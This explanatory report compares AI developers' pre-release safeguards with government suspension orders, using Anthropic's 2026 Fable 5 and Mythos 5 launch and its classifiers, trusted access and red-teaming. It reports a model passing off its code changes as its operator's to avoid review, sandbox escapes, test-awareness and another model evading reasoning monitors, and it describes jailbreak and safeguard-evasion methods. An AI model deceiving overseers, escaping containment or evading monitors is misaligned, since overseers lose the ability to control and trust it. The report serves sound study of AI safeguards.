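# Pre-deployment safeguards by AI developers compared with post-release government intervention

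## What are the two approaches, and what are they meant to prevent?

Both the company that builds a powerful AI model and the government of a country where the company works can keep the model from causing serious harm. Developers mostly act before release, by building protections into a model and testing them. Governments can also act after release, by ordering a developer to suspend, restrict or withdraw the model. The two approaches came into conflict in June 2026, when a US export control order led the AI company Anthropic to switch off its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after launch.

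### Models and releases

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Because it is general-purpose, the same model that drafts letters can also write attack code or reason about viruses.

The core of any such model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. Releasing a model can mean different things, depending on who gets the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues) describes a range of options, from models that nobody outside the company can use, to models available through chat applications and programming interfaces, to models whose weights anyone can download.

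A hosted model, such as Fable 5, runs on the developer's or a cloud provider's computers. Users send requests and receive answers without getting a copy of the model. Because every request goes through those computers, a repair or shutdown there affects all users at once.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and keep a copy. If hosting sites delete theirs, that stops casual users but not people who have already saved the file. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. People with a copy can also retrain the model until it stops refusing harmful requests, or remove the code that filters them. A suspension order therefore works on hosted models but has very little effect once the weights are public.

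### Safeguards, and how people get past them

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop people from using a model to cause serious harm, or to stop the model itself from causing it. Examples include training a model to refuse to write ransomware and reviewing past traffic for signs of an attack. Every safeguard fails sometimes, so developers use several together, a strategy they call defence in depth. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers combining safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards.

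Much of the argument over Fable 5 concerns a safeguard called a classifier, a separate automated system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it flags as harmful. Suppose a user asks Fable 5 to link several software flaws into a working attack. The classifier stops Fable 5 from responding, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. This fallback lowers the risk because, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the most dangerous requests.

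Classifiers can block harmless requests or let harmful ones through, and a developer can choose which mistake to make more often. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks a band of requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones pass. This band, the safety margin, may include a programmer's request for help with an ordinary bug.

The margin exists because so much security work is dual use, meaning useful for both defence and attack. A bank's engineers scan its software for flaws to repair them, and a thief scans the same software to break in. Their requests to a model can be word for word the same. In its account of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic describes the harder case of penetration testing, in which a company hires specialists to attack its own systems. The specialists gain entry by unexpected means, raise their own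 privileges and move from machine to machine, just as criminals do. They differ from criminals in who they are and whose permission they have, and a classifier given only text has no good way to check either.

Developers can get round this through trusted access, which gives a less restricted model to users whose identity and purpose they have vetted. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Everyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for Mythos.

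Uplift is the help a model gives an attacker beyond what other available tools already give, so it depends on the date as well as the model. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A model that could find Log4Shell just before then would have given an attacker something no other tool offered, but finding it today provides no uplift because every scanner detects it. Many disputes about whether a safeguard failure matters are about what other tools already offered at the time.

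A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one task or a few. For example, it might get the model to write attack code for one flaw but fail on everything else. A universal jailbreak unlocks most or all tasks in a harmful domain, so an attacker can use one technique from the first search for weak points to the theft of data. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, uses "universal" slightly differently, only for techniques that work across many different requests, possibly in unrelated domains. Its example is "Do Anything Now", a block of text that early ChatGPT users could add to almost any forbidden question to get an answer.

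Developers look for jailbreaks through red-teaming, which means authorised attempts to break a system's safeguards to find their weaknesses. In cybersecurity, for example, developers may pay outside researchers to get attack code from a model and report how they did it. A pre-deployment evaluation is broader than red-teaming and also covers what the model could do without its safeguards.

### The harms at issue

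Cyberattack is the most immediate security risk. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) reports that in 2025 an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools, over many steps) placed among the top 5% of teams in a major cybersecurity competition, and that criminals could already buy ready-made AI attack tools on underground markets. Models have improved a great deal since. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of the 1,829 published software flaws in a test by Anthropic. Because those flaws were already known, the score measures skill at searching and is only weak evidence of the damage a model could do, but searching used to be the scarce and expensive part of an attack. Models of this class also handle other stages,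 such as reconnaissance and movement through a network. When Anthropic announced Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it said it had therefore designed the classifiers to cover offensive work in general and not only the writing of exploits.

A second concern is that models could help people develop biological or chemical weapons, though the evidence for this is less direct. Anthropic tested whether models could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a small virus used to deliver gene therapies. Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, without being trained for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, but how much is uncertain, because Anthropic notes that shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting. The company still launched Fable 5 with a fallback on most biology and chemistry requests,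 accepting that this would turn away a good deal of legitimate research.

The remaining danger is that an agent can take harmful actions while pursuing an ordinary goal, even without a malicious user. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* describes a case in the company's own testing where the model tried to pass off its code changes as its human operator's to avoid a required second review. Anthropic has since measured a related tendency by placing models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep them from affecting anything outside. Most of the more than 1,800 test scenarios could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the enclosure in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. This is a large improvement, but Mythos 5.2 also stated more often than earlier Claude models that it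 might be in a test, and a model that suspects this may behave differently elsewhere. Classifiers that look for malicious requests offer limited protection against this danger because the request may be innocent.

### The life of a model

Developers and governments can act at several points, and "before release" covers more of them than the phrase suggests.

| Stage | What happens | What the developer can do | What a government can do |
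|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The model learns from data, then from further training on chosen tasks | Filter dangerous material out of the data; train the model to refuse | Influence access to computing power and data |
| Internal use | Staff put the model to work inside the company | Limit who uses it and what it can reach | Require reports on internal use |
| Testing | Staff and outsiders measure dangerous capabilities and attack the safeguards | Strengthen safeguards; delay release | Run its own tests |
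| Limited release | Vetted organisations get access | Choose partners and monitor their use | Ask for earlier access; help choose partners |
| General release | The public gets access | Block requests; watch for misuse | Order the developer to restrict or suspend access |
| Later updates | The developer changes safeguards or issues new versions | Repair, retune or withdraw | Test repairs; lift or extend an order |

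The stages overlap in practice, and testing continues throughout. Anthropic's Mythos line went through the later stages quickly. In April 2026 the company gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of cyber defenders and makers of critical software through Project Glasswing. By early June the programme had grown from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and by 9 November the line had reached version 5.2.

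Outsiders see less of a model's internal use than of any other stage. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often run versions of their models that comply with any request, and may let them read private code or start training runs. Customers and journalists don't use these versions, so they can't report problems with them. Laws also cover internal use unevenly. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, call for quarterly summaries of internal use, whereas a federal bill of the same year, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would allow enforcement only once a company releases a system externally. Safeguards that are ready only at launch can therefore come well after a model has started doing consequential work.

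### Before or after, voluntary or compulsory

Decisions made before release have to be based on tests, while decisions made afterward can draw on evidence from real use, though some of the harm may have happened by then. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem the evidence dilemma, in which policymakers who act early risk introducing useless or unnecessary rules, while waiting risks serious harm without adequate protection.

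Whether a measure comes before or after release is independent of whether it is voluntary or compulsory. There are real cases of all four combinations, including compulsory safeguards by developers before release and voluntary action after it.

Before release, governments often take part by invitation. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to the most cyber-capable models. The access would last up to 30 days and come before the limited release to other trusted partners, rather than just before the public release. The order states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. Governments also impose some requirements before release, mostly duties to disclose. Kwon and Casper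 explain that, under the EU's AI Act and its code of practice, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must provide detailed reports when they place a model on the market.

The clearest compulsory measure after release is the suspension order, a binding government instruction to stop or restrict access to a model. Developers also act at this stage by retraining classifiers, paying for reports of new jailbreaks and, at any time they choose, withdrawing a hosted model. In June 2026, Anthropic itself cut off access for all customers, although its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* describes an order that covered only foreign nationals. A company acting on its own judgement would cut off access in the same way. The distinction between voluntary and compulsory measures is not always clear. Anthropic trained a new classifier while the export controls were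 still in force, so it is hard to call that repair fully voluntary.

The administration disclaimed mandatory licensing on 2 June but issued a binding order ten days later. Although Anthropic objected to that order, it said in the same statement that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, as long as they use a transparent process set out in statute.

### Four measures for comparing them

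The most important measure is how much harm is prevented, but it is also the hardest to observe because an attack that never happened leaves no record. Estimating it requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. If an attacker can get the same help from another model in five minutes, blocking the request on the first model prevents almost no harm, however dangerous the request looks. Most of the available evidence is therefore indirect and consists of test results, how much effort a jailbreak takes, and how much it helps an attacker.

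Speed here means the time between discovering a danger and having working protection against it. A classifier that already covers the danger acts during the conversation, but one that misses it needs retraining, which took Anthropic less than three weeks in June 2026. A government order can take effect within hours, but only after someone has noticed the problem and persuaded officials that it is serious.

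The burden on legitimate users covers everything that harmless people lose. At launch, Fable 5's classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the effect varies by user. A biologist would meet the fallback on most professional questions, while a novelist might never see it. This burden can fall over time. In early testing, Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, and the company says the safeguards remained as robust, according to Help Net Security. A full suspension takes the model from everyone, including the defenders who were using it to repair software.

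Reversibility is how easily someone can undo a decision that turns out to be wrong. A developer can narrow a safety margin and a government can lift an order, though users will still have lost time. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, however, it cannot recall the copies, whatever it later discovers about what the model can do.

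## What do developers build in before release, and how does each layer work?

Developers decide what protections a model needs by measuring what it can do with its protections switched off. The large developers have written down in advance which abilities call for which protections. The level of ability that triggers a protection is usually called a capability threshold. Anthropic sets out its cyber thresholds in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which describes how the company meets its duties under California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice.

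### Capability thresholds

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the testing report published at launch, describes the framework's two tiers for cyberattack. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful technical help to someone attacking with known methods, but still needs people to complete a large operation. A Tier 2 model can run an operation from start to finish by itself, develop new offensive methods and adapt to stay inside a network.

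Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in Tier 1, the lower tier. The company still added classifiers to the public version, Fable 5, to block offensive cyber work, because the model had done very well in tests of attack skills.

One of these tests, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw into an exploit, meaning code that uses the flaw to take control. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, along with the patch that repairs it. It has 300 turns to build the exploit. Automatic checks award up to 16 flags for completing stages that range from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. Across 41 flaws, Mythos 5 averaged 10.44 flags in a single uninterrupted attempt, and it reached the final stage on more than half of the flaws.

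The Firefox 147 test starts from crashes that an earlier Claude model found in the browser. The model being tested has to pick a usable crash and develop it into an exploit that copies a secret file. The test environment lacks the browser's own sandbox, so a successful exploit would not be enough to break into a real user's computer.

| Test (safeguards off) | What it counts | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
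|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Share of available flags | 78% | 69% | 40% |
| Firefox 147 | Attempts that end in a working exploit | 88.4% | 70.8% | 8.8% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Targets where the model finds at least a memory-safety crash | 80.0% | 76.7% | 61.5% |
| CyberGym | Known flaws reproduced from a description | 83.8% | 83.1% | 78.1% |

Mythos 5 is only moderately better than Opus 4.8 at finding flaws, but far better at exploiting them. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 often got partway to an exploit but failed to finish it.

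The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, tested early versions of Mythos 5 on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. On a range modelled on a company network, Mythos 5 completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts. A newer range is similar but has basic defences such as antivirus software on every machine. No model has got past step 21 of 23 on that one. Mythos 5 also failed on a simulated industrial control system, which Mythos Preview had completed in three of ten attempts. The institute concluded that Mythos 5 can attack small, weakly secured company networks once it has a way in. Its ranges had no active defenders, so a real network might be harder, but the institute thought a larger computing allowance would probably have raised the scores.

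Six complete attacks without human help look much like Tier 2. The model stays out of that tier partly because these networks are small and partly because Tier 2 requires new offensive methods. The novelty requirement has come to matter more since then. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, Anthropic reports that the model is getting closer to Tier 2 and completing more tasks by itself, but that the company has not yet seen novel offensive capability. Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits in 98% of the Firefox attempts, but tests of this kind give little evidence about novelty because most of them start from known flaws.

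Anthropic's biology thresholds raise the same difficulty. The higher one, CB-2, covers models that can substitute for the experts whose scarcity is the main barrier to developing new biological or chemical weapons. In one exercise, pairs of one biologist and one language model specialist designed a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three pairs with a generalist biologist beat all three pairs with a plant disease specialist. The teams had 16 hours, and the graders estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 but said this was much less clear than for earlier models, and it restricted Fable 5 on biology anyway. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agrees with the same decision about the later Mythos 5.2 but objects that Anthropic gathers scores and then makes a judgement without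 having said what score would have triggered the threshold.

This kind of threshold leaves a lot to the company's discretion. Anthropic chose to add protections early for Fable 5, but the wording of the tiers did not require it to.

### Filtering the training data

The earliest layer is filtering the training data. Before training starts, a developer can find and delete exploit tutorials, malware code and similar material. Anthropic describes its own filtering only in general terms, saying that it removes duplicates and classifies documents.

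Moonshot, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights, went further and removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which was still 48 points above the previous model's 33%.

The effect was probably so small because hacking draws mostly on general skills. A model that can read code closely, notice mistakes and carry out a long plan has much of what an attacker needs, and Moonshot could hardly remove those skills without ruining the model's ability to program. Filtering probably works better when the danger comes from particular facts.

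Filtering has an advantage over most other layers because it stays with the weights, so someone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro can't switch it off. They can, however, train the model on the material that was filtered out, or paste some of it into a request.

### Training the model to refuse

After a model's initial training, the developer trains it further on the behaviour it wants, which includes declining dangerous requests. Anthropic tested the result in Mythos 5 with single requests in seven languages across 16 areas of its usage policy. With no classifiers running, the model responded harmlessly to 97.09% of the harmful requests. It refused 0.03% of legitimate requests on sensitive subjects.

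A trained model can also consider a whole conversation. In one test, a simulated user asked for the parts of a covert influence campaign one at a time, presenting each as a separate technical question. Mythos 5 declined the later requests because of what the earlier ones added up to. A filter that checked each message separately would probably have let the later ones through.

Still, roughly three in a hundred harmful requests got through on the first try, and attackers can try again. Refusals also depend on what the model takes to be true about the user. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5, so this layer can get weaker from one model to the next. Standing instructions that the developer puts before each conversation help a little, raising Fable 5's rate of harmless responses from 96.94% to 98.51% on Anthropic's own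 chat service.

### Classifiers, and the path of one request

Suppose a Fable 5 user pastes in a browser crash report and asks for code that uses the crash to take control of the browser.

As Fable 5 processes the request, it produces a very large number of intermediate values called activations. A probe, a small detector trained to pick out certain patterns in these values, screens all traffic. This adds little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. The probe would give a request to tidy a spreadsheet a low score, and the user would receive Fable's answer without noticing the check.

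The exploit request gets a high score, so the system passes the conversation on to the classifier, a second language model. The combined results of the probe and classifier determine whether the system blocks the conversation. Running the classifier on every message would take a lot of computation, and the probe reduces the number it has to process. The combination may also be harder to fool, because an attacker who disguises a request in innocent words has to get past both the classifier, which processes the text, and the probe, which works on Fable's internal activity.

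After a block, the chat applications automatically switch to an Opus model. A company that has built its own software on Anthropic's programming interface gets a refusal with a reason by default, but can choose to have an Opus model answer instead.

To train the classifier, Anthropic collected examples of harmful cyber exchanges and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it worried about most. It then added attacks from automated red-teaming systems over several rounds. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model uses tools, because these would let someone misuse the model on a large scale.

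Safeguards can also be late to block a long task. On ExploitBench, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average. The delay may not matter much, since Anthropic reported at launch that the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on its cyber tests. However, nobody in those tests was trying to get past the classifiers, so the tests didn't measure how well they work against people who do.

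### What the classifiers block

Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories, which it published when Fable 5 returned in July.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems; evading antivirus software; sending stolen data to an attacker | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; writing exploits; moving from machine to machine; finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to legitimate users |
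| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly reachable systems; finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding; debugging; installing patches; taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from mistakes |

A technique falls in the prohibited category if it offers attackers far more than it offers defenders. Anthropic blocks even some techniques that defenders regularly use, such as evading detection, because they can do so much harm and appear so often in real attacks.

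Searching for flaws was the hardest activity to classify as allowed or blocked. Anthropic wanted to block Fable 5 only from finding flaws that other models would miss, but a classifier can't easily predict at the start what a search will find. Which flaws other models would miss also changes whenever another company releases a better model.

Fable 5.1 uses a simpler rule. Anthropic now lets everyone search for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but blocks searches in compiled binaries, the form in which most commercial software reaches users. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code of their own systems, while attackers often have only the finished program. The rule is sensible for a bank's private software but does less for open-source software, because attackers can read the source as easily as anyone else.

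### The safety margin in numbers

An example with invented numbers illustrates the downside of broadening a classifier so that it catches more harmless requests. Anthropic has not published the equivalent figures for Fable 5.

If one million users each send one request and 0.1% of the requests are harmful, the classifier screens 1,000 harmful requests and 999,000 harmless ones. With a narrow margin, it might catch 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly block 0.5% of the harmless ones. With a wide margin, it might catch 99% and wrongly block 4%.

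| | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 900 | 990 |
| Harmful requests missed | 100 | 10 |
| Harmless users wrongly blocked | 4,995 | 39,960 |
| Harmless users blocked for each harmful request caught | about 6 | about 40 |

Widening the margin stops 90 more harmful requests and blocks 34,965 more harmless users, or nearly 390 for each extra harmful request. Most of this imbalance arises because there are 999 harmless requests for every harmful one, so one percentage point is 9,990 harmless requests but only 10 harmful ones. The harmful requests that a narrow margin misses also tend to look like ordinary work, so widening the margin enough to catch them blocks ordinary work too.

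In this example, the wide margin is worth using if a missed harmful request does, on average, more than about 390 times as much damage as a wrong block. That threshold isn't high when a wrongly blocked user still gets an answer from a slightly weaker model and a missed request could lead to a ransomware attack, although many missed requests would never lead to a successful attack.

Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of getting through at least once under the narrow margin and about a 10% chance under the wide one. Real attempts aren't independent, and ten tries in a row may attract attention, but the wide margin has a bigger advantage against repeated attempts than the table shows.

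Anthropic chose a much wider margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at the company, told Axios that it was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, in part because a more precise classifier would have taken longer to build.

At launch, Anthropic hid a safeguard that limited the use of Fable 5 for building rival frontier models, but within days it reversed the decision and apologised. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's explanation that a visible safeguard has to be more robust because people can probe it, and that for the time being this meant more false alarms.

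The number of blocks has fallen since then. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing, mainly on everyday questions about topics like symptoms and lab results. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 had about 60% fewer cyber blocks and about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1. Earlier, the classifier that Anthropic added during the June suspension had increased false alarms in routine coding.

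Blocks may fall because the developer set a less strict threshold, which lets more harmful requests through, or decided that some activity is acceptable, as with source code in Fable 5.1. They may also fall because a new classifier better distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Only this last change reduces wrong blocks without letting more harmful requests through or allowing more kinds of activity. Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2's safeguards are no less robust would suggest a better classifier, but the number of blocks can't confirm that.

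### Fallback to a weaker model

The wide margin is tolerable because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, so a programmer whose harmless question sets off the classifier still gets a good answer. Anthropic argues that an attacker gains nothing from using Fable 5 instead of Opus 4.8, because the classifiers fired so consistently in its cyber tests that the two models performed almost identically.

The fallback is therefore only as safe as the model behind it. Opus 4.8 rarely finishes an exploit, as the Firefox results show, so the fallback removes most of the danger from exploit development. It removes much less of the help with finding flaws, because Opus 4.8 scored within six points of Mythos 5 on CyberGym.

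Choosing a fallback model gets harder as the whole product line improves. When Fable 5 came out, the rule was to fall back to the most recent Opus model. Fable 5.1 and 5.2 still send cyber requests to Opus 4.8, although Anthropic has released newer Opus models, and Fable 5.2 sends biology requests to one of them, Opus 5. The Firefox test suggests why Anthropic has kept cyber requests on the older model. Opus 5 wrote working exploits in 52.4% of attempts, against 8.8% for Opus 4.8, so switching to it would have given blocked users a model much more capable of attacks. But defenders who set off the classifier get an increasingly old model.

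### Trusted access

Trusted access adds information about who is making a request, which classifiers lack. Anthropic started with a strict version, Project Glasswing, because in April 2026 it didn't yet have safeguards it considered strong enough to release Mythos Preview publicly. When Mythos 5 replaced the preview in June, the Glasswing partners received it with the cyber safeguards lifted.

Anthropic lifts safeguards by field. When it launched Fable 5, it planned a separate programme for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry blocks but keep the cyber blocks, so a stolen account at a gene therapy laboratory would be of little use for writing ransomware. By November, organisations could apply through a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, both of which the company had recently expanded.

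A short list leaves out most defenders. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks told Help Net Security that a capability in the hands of only 200 organisations barely makes a difference to the industry, and that defenders can match attackers' speed only when everyone can check their own code. A hospital with two IT staff is unlikely to apply for a vetting programme, even though its software needs checking as much as a bank's.

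Claude Security uses Mythos to scan a customer's code and suggest repairs for a person to review. It is open to all of Anthropic's enterprise customers, including those outside the verification programme, but they get only the results of the scan and no direct access to the model. Restricting the task in this way reduces reliance on identity checks, though people without an enterprise contract still can't use the product.

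### Keeping and reviewing traffic

Some misuse can't be detected from any single conversation, because an attacker can split a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces and spread them over several days or accounts. The developer needs a record of past requests to find such patterns.

Many business customers had contracts under which Anthropic kept no record of their traffic. With Fable 5, the company began to require that all traffic on its Mythos-class models be kept for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' cloud services. Anthropic says this changed nothing for people on consumer plans, whose conversations it already kept. According to *Covered Models*, Anthropic's list of the models under this rule, automated systems review the stored data for harmful content. The company deletes the data after 30 days unless it is investigating a safety problem or the law requires it to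 keep the record. It has promised to log every time an employee looks at the data and not to train new models on it.

This layer works after the event, so it can't stop the first harmful answer. But the company can use it to close accounts, learn how a new jailbreak works and collect examples for retraining the classifiers. Staff can also review what the classifiers blocked by mistake.

Banks, hospitals and other firms with strict privacy duties objected to another company holding their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced an alternative that the company developed with more than 100 customers. The records stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, and Anthropic's automated monitoring runs on them there. In November the system was still in private testing with customers including Salesforce and Stripe. Until it is ready, eligible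 customers may use Fable without data retention. Classifiers still check their requests in real time, but Anthropic has no stored records to search for a slow, scattered attack. The gap is probably small because these are known companies using the model in their own business, though a thief with a stolen company login would benefit from it.

Fable 5.2 also has stronger protection against distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk and trains another model on them. The copy can gain much of the original's skill without its safeguards. Anthropic says this protection cuts the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%.

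### How other developers compare

OpenAI's arrangements resemble Anthropic's. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also has two thresholds, called High and Critical. A model that reaches High must have adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical must have them during development as well. The Critical rule partly covers internal use, which safeguards added at launch do not. OpenAI gives unrestricted versions of its cyber-capable models only to vetted researchers, companies and government partners, according to Axios. The Stack reports that OpenAI introduced a policy on monitoring data held by customers a month before Anthropic did.

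OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In OpenAI's tests, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the model was in some cases better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These monitors look for harmful behaviour by the model itself, so a probe or classifier aimed at users' requests would not replace them.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) uses critical capability levels. The company runs early-warning tests with alert thresholds below those levels, so that it has time to prepare protections before a model reaches them. Anthropic did something similar when it added safeguards to a Tier 1 model, but Google has made early warning part of its procedure.

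All three companies host their most capable models, so they can use every layer. Moonshot can do so only for people who use Kimi through its own service. A downloaded copy keeps only the effects of the data filtering and the refusal training.

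## How well do these safeguards hold under attack?

Fable 5's safeguards work very well against people who don't try to evade them. They flagged nearly every attempt on ExploitBench, and Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers later caught every harmful example in its test of their coverage. Because real attackers do try to evade safeguards, it is more useful to have skilled people or other models spend hours or days looking for a way through.

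When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said it expected the classifiers to hold up for several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to be perfectly robust. It also promised to repair them quickly if anyone made a universal jailbreak public. It is fair to judge the results by this fairly modest standard.

### The tests before launch

Anthropic reports thousands of hours of red-teaming by its own staff, private companies, the US government and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Most of the companies worked from a set of tasks written by Anthropic, such as exploiting a flaw, building ransomware or a worm, or taking over a target system. Some tasks took a few tool calls and others a long session. Anthropic picked tasks that its older models Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually finish, so if a tester failed, it was probably because of the safeguards rather than a lack of skill in the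 model.

Many of the testers attacked Claude Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5. Opus 4.8 had the same classifier and a probe that Anthropic had trained on the same data as Fable 5's probe. Each probe is specific to its model, so Anthropic describes the two systems only as similar.

| Test | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Stand-in | About 100,000 attempts | Two task-specific jailbreaks, no universal one |
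| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns in each run | 5% of tasks completed |
| Trajectory Labs | Stand-in | Five days adapting one attack, about five more on another | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Not specified | About 20 hours | No success on a ransomware task |
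| ALICE | Stand-in | Not specified | No task completed |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful single request answered |
| AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, some steps of longer tasks |

Anthropic ran both bounties with Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Participants worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. They could write the model's standing instructions and use other models, as long as the model under test did the key intellectual work. Both successful jailbreaks in the public contest were on simpler tasks with more defensive uses, and each unlocked only its own task.

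Anthropic estimates that the 100,000 attempts took something like 1,000 hours of effort, or an average of 36 seconds each. Most were probably quick variations on an idea, so the number of attempts makes the testing look deeper than it was.

In the private contest, vetted participants made 2,000 submissions attacking Fable 5 itself, and none succeeded. The submissions weren't a random sample of everything attackers will try. If they had been, the true success rate would very probably be below 0.15%, because the 95% upper limit after *n* tries with no successes is about 3/*n*. Anthropic says the vetting and the contest's short run kept the number of attempts down, and it has since moved the contest to hourly pay to keep people working on such a hard target.

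Participants in both contests also couldn't do two things that a real attacker can: automate attacks on a large scale through programming access to the model, and go back to an earlier point in the conversation after a block and try again.

Anthropic's automated attacker was a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual training to refuse. It tried to get another model to complete the shorter tasks in the set. It had up to 400 turns and could rewind or start over after a block. It completed 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7 and 57% against Opus 4.8, both with their ordinary safeguards. It completed 5% against Fable 5, even though Fable 5 is more capable than Opus 4.8.

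Anthropic doesn't regard the remaining 5% as a significant weakness, because some of the tasks are simple and dual use. This may well be right, but it depends on which tasks got through, and the company gives no breakdown. An attacker built on a stronger model than Opus 4.7 might do better.

Trajectory Labs got furthest of the private companies. It had a method that exploited a Firefox flaw under an earlier version of the safeguards, and took five days to adapt it to the launch version. It also bypassed the safeguards on several simpler tasks, but none of those methods worked on other tasks.

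Trajectory Labs then spent about five days on Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which AISI had announced in February 2026 as an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. It got some answers to single questions and made a little progress on longer tasks, but it didn't find a universal jailbreak. This is one of the more informative results in the set, because the technique had already beaten strong defences elsewhere. However, five days is not long, and the technique's inventors might have got further with it.

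The other companies had less success. 10a Labs found that the classifiers reacted to risky words and also to the overall pattern of an operation once enough of its pieces had appeared together. ALICE noticed inconsistent blocking of borderline requests but couldn't get the stand-in to finish any task. The unnamed partner tried 30 public jailbreaks and found Fable 5 the most robust model it had tested. But public jailbreaks are the easiest for a developer to prepare for, so this result is only weak evidence of how the model would handle new ones.

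### How AISI got past the safeguards within hours without a universal jailbreak

AISI's red-teamers invented a new jailbreak within a few hours of getting access to the launch version. It got the model to answer single questions about offensive work, such as finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they had extended it to longer tasks that involve using tools over many steps. The model then sometimes carried out several malicious steps, but the testers couldn't reliably get it to complete a whole task. They were still modifying the attack when Fable 5 came out.

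Anthropic could therefore truthfully say that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, even though AISI had broken through in hours. Getting an answer to one question is a much smaller success than completing an attack, and the safeguards have far fewer chances to prevent a single answer.

Suppose a jailbreak gets past the safeguards on 95% of turns. A one-question attack works 95% of the time, but an attack that needs 40 successful turns in a row works only about 13% of the time (0.95 to the power of 40), if the turns are independent. These numbers are invented, and real turns aren't independent, but they show why a jailbreak can work very well on single questions and still fail on a long task. The success rate drops much less if the attacker can go back one step after every block, which is why the ability to rewind matters so much in these tests.

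The safeguards held up better against long attacks with little human help, which are a large part of what makes Mythos-class models dangerous. Someone who gets an answer to one question still has to do the rest of the work. But an expert may need only one good answer, and AISI did not report whether the answers it obtained were better than those Opus 4.8 would have given.

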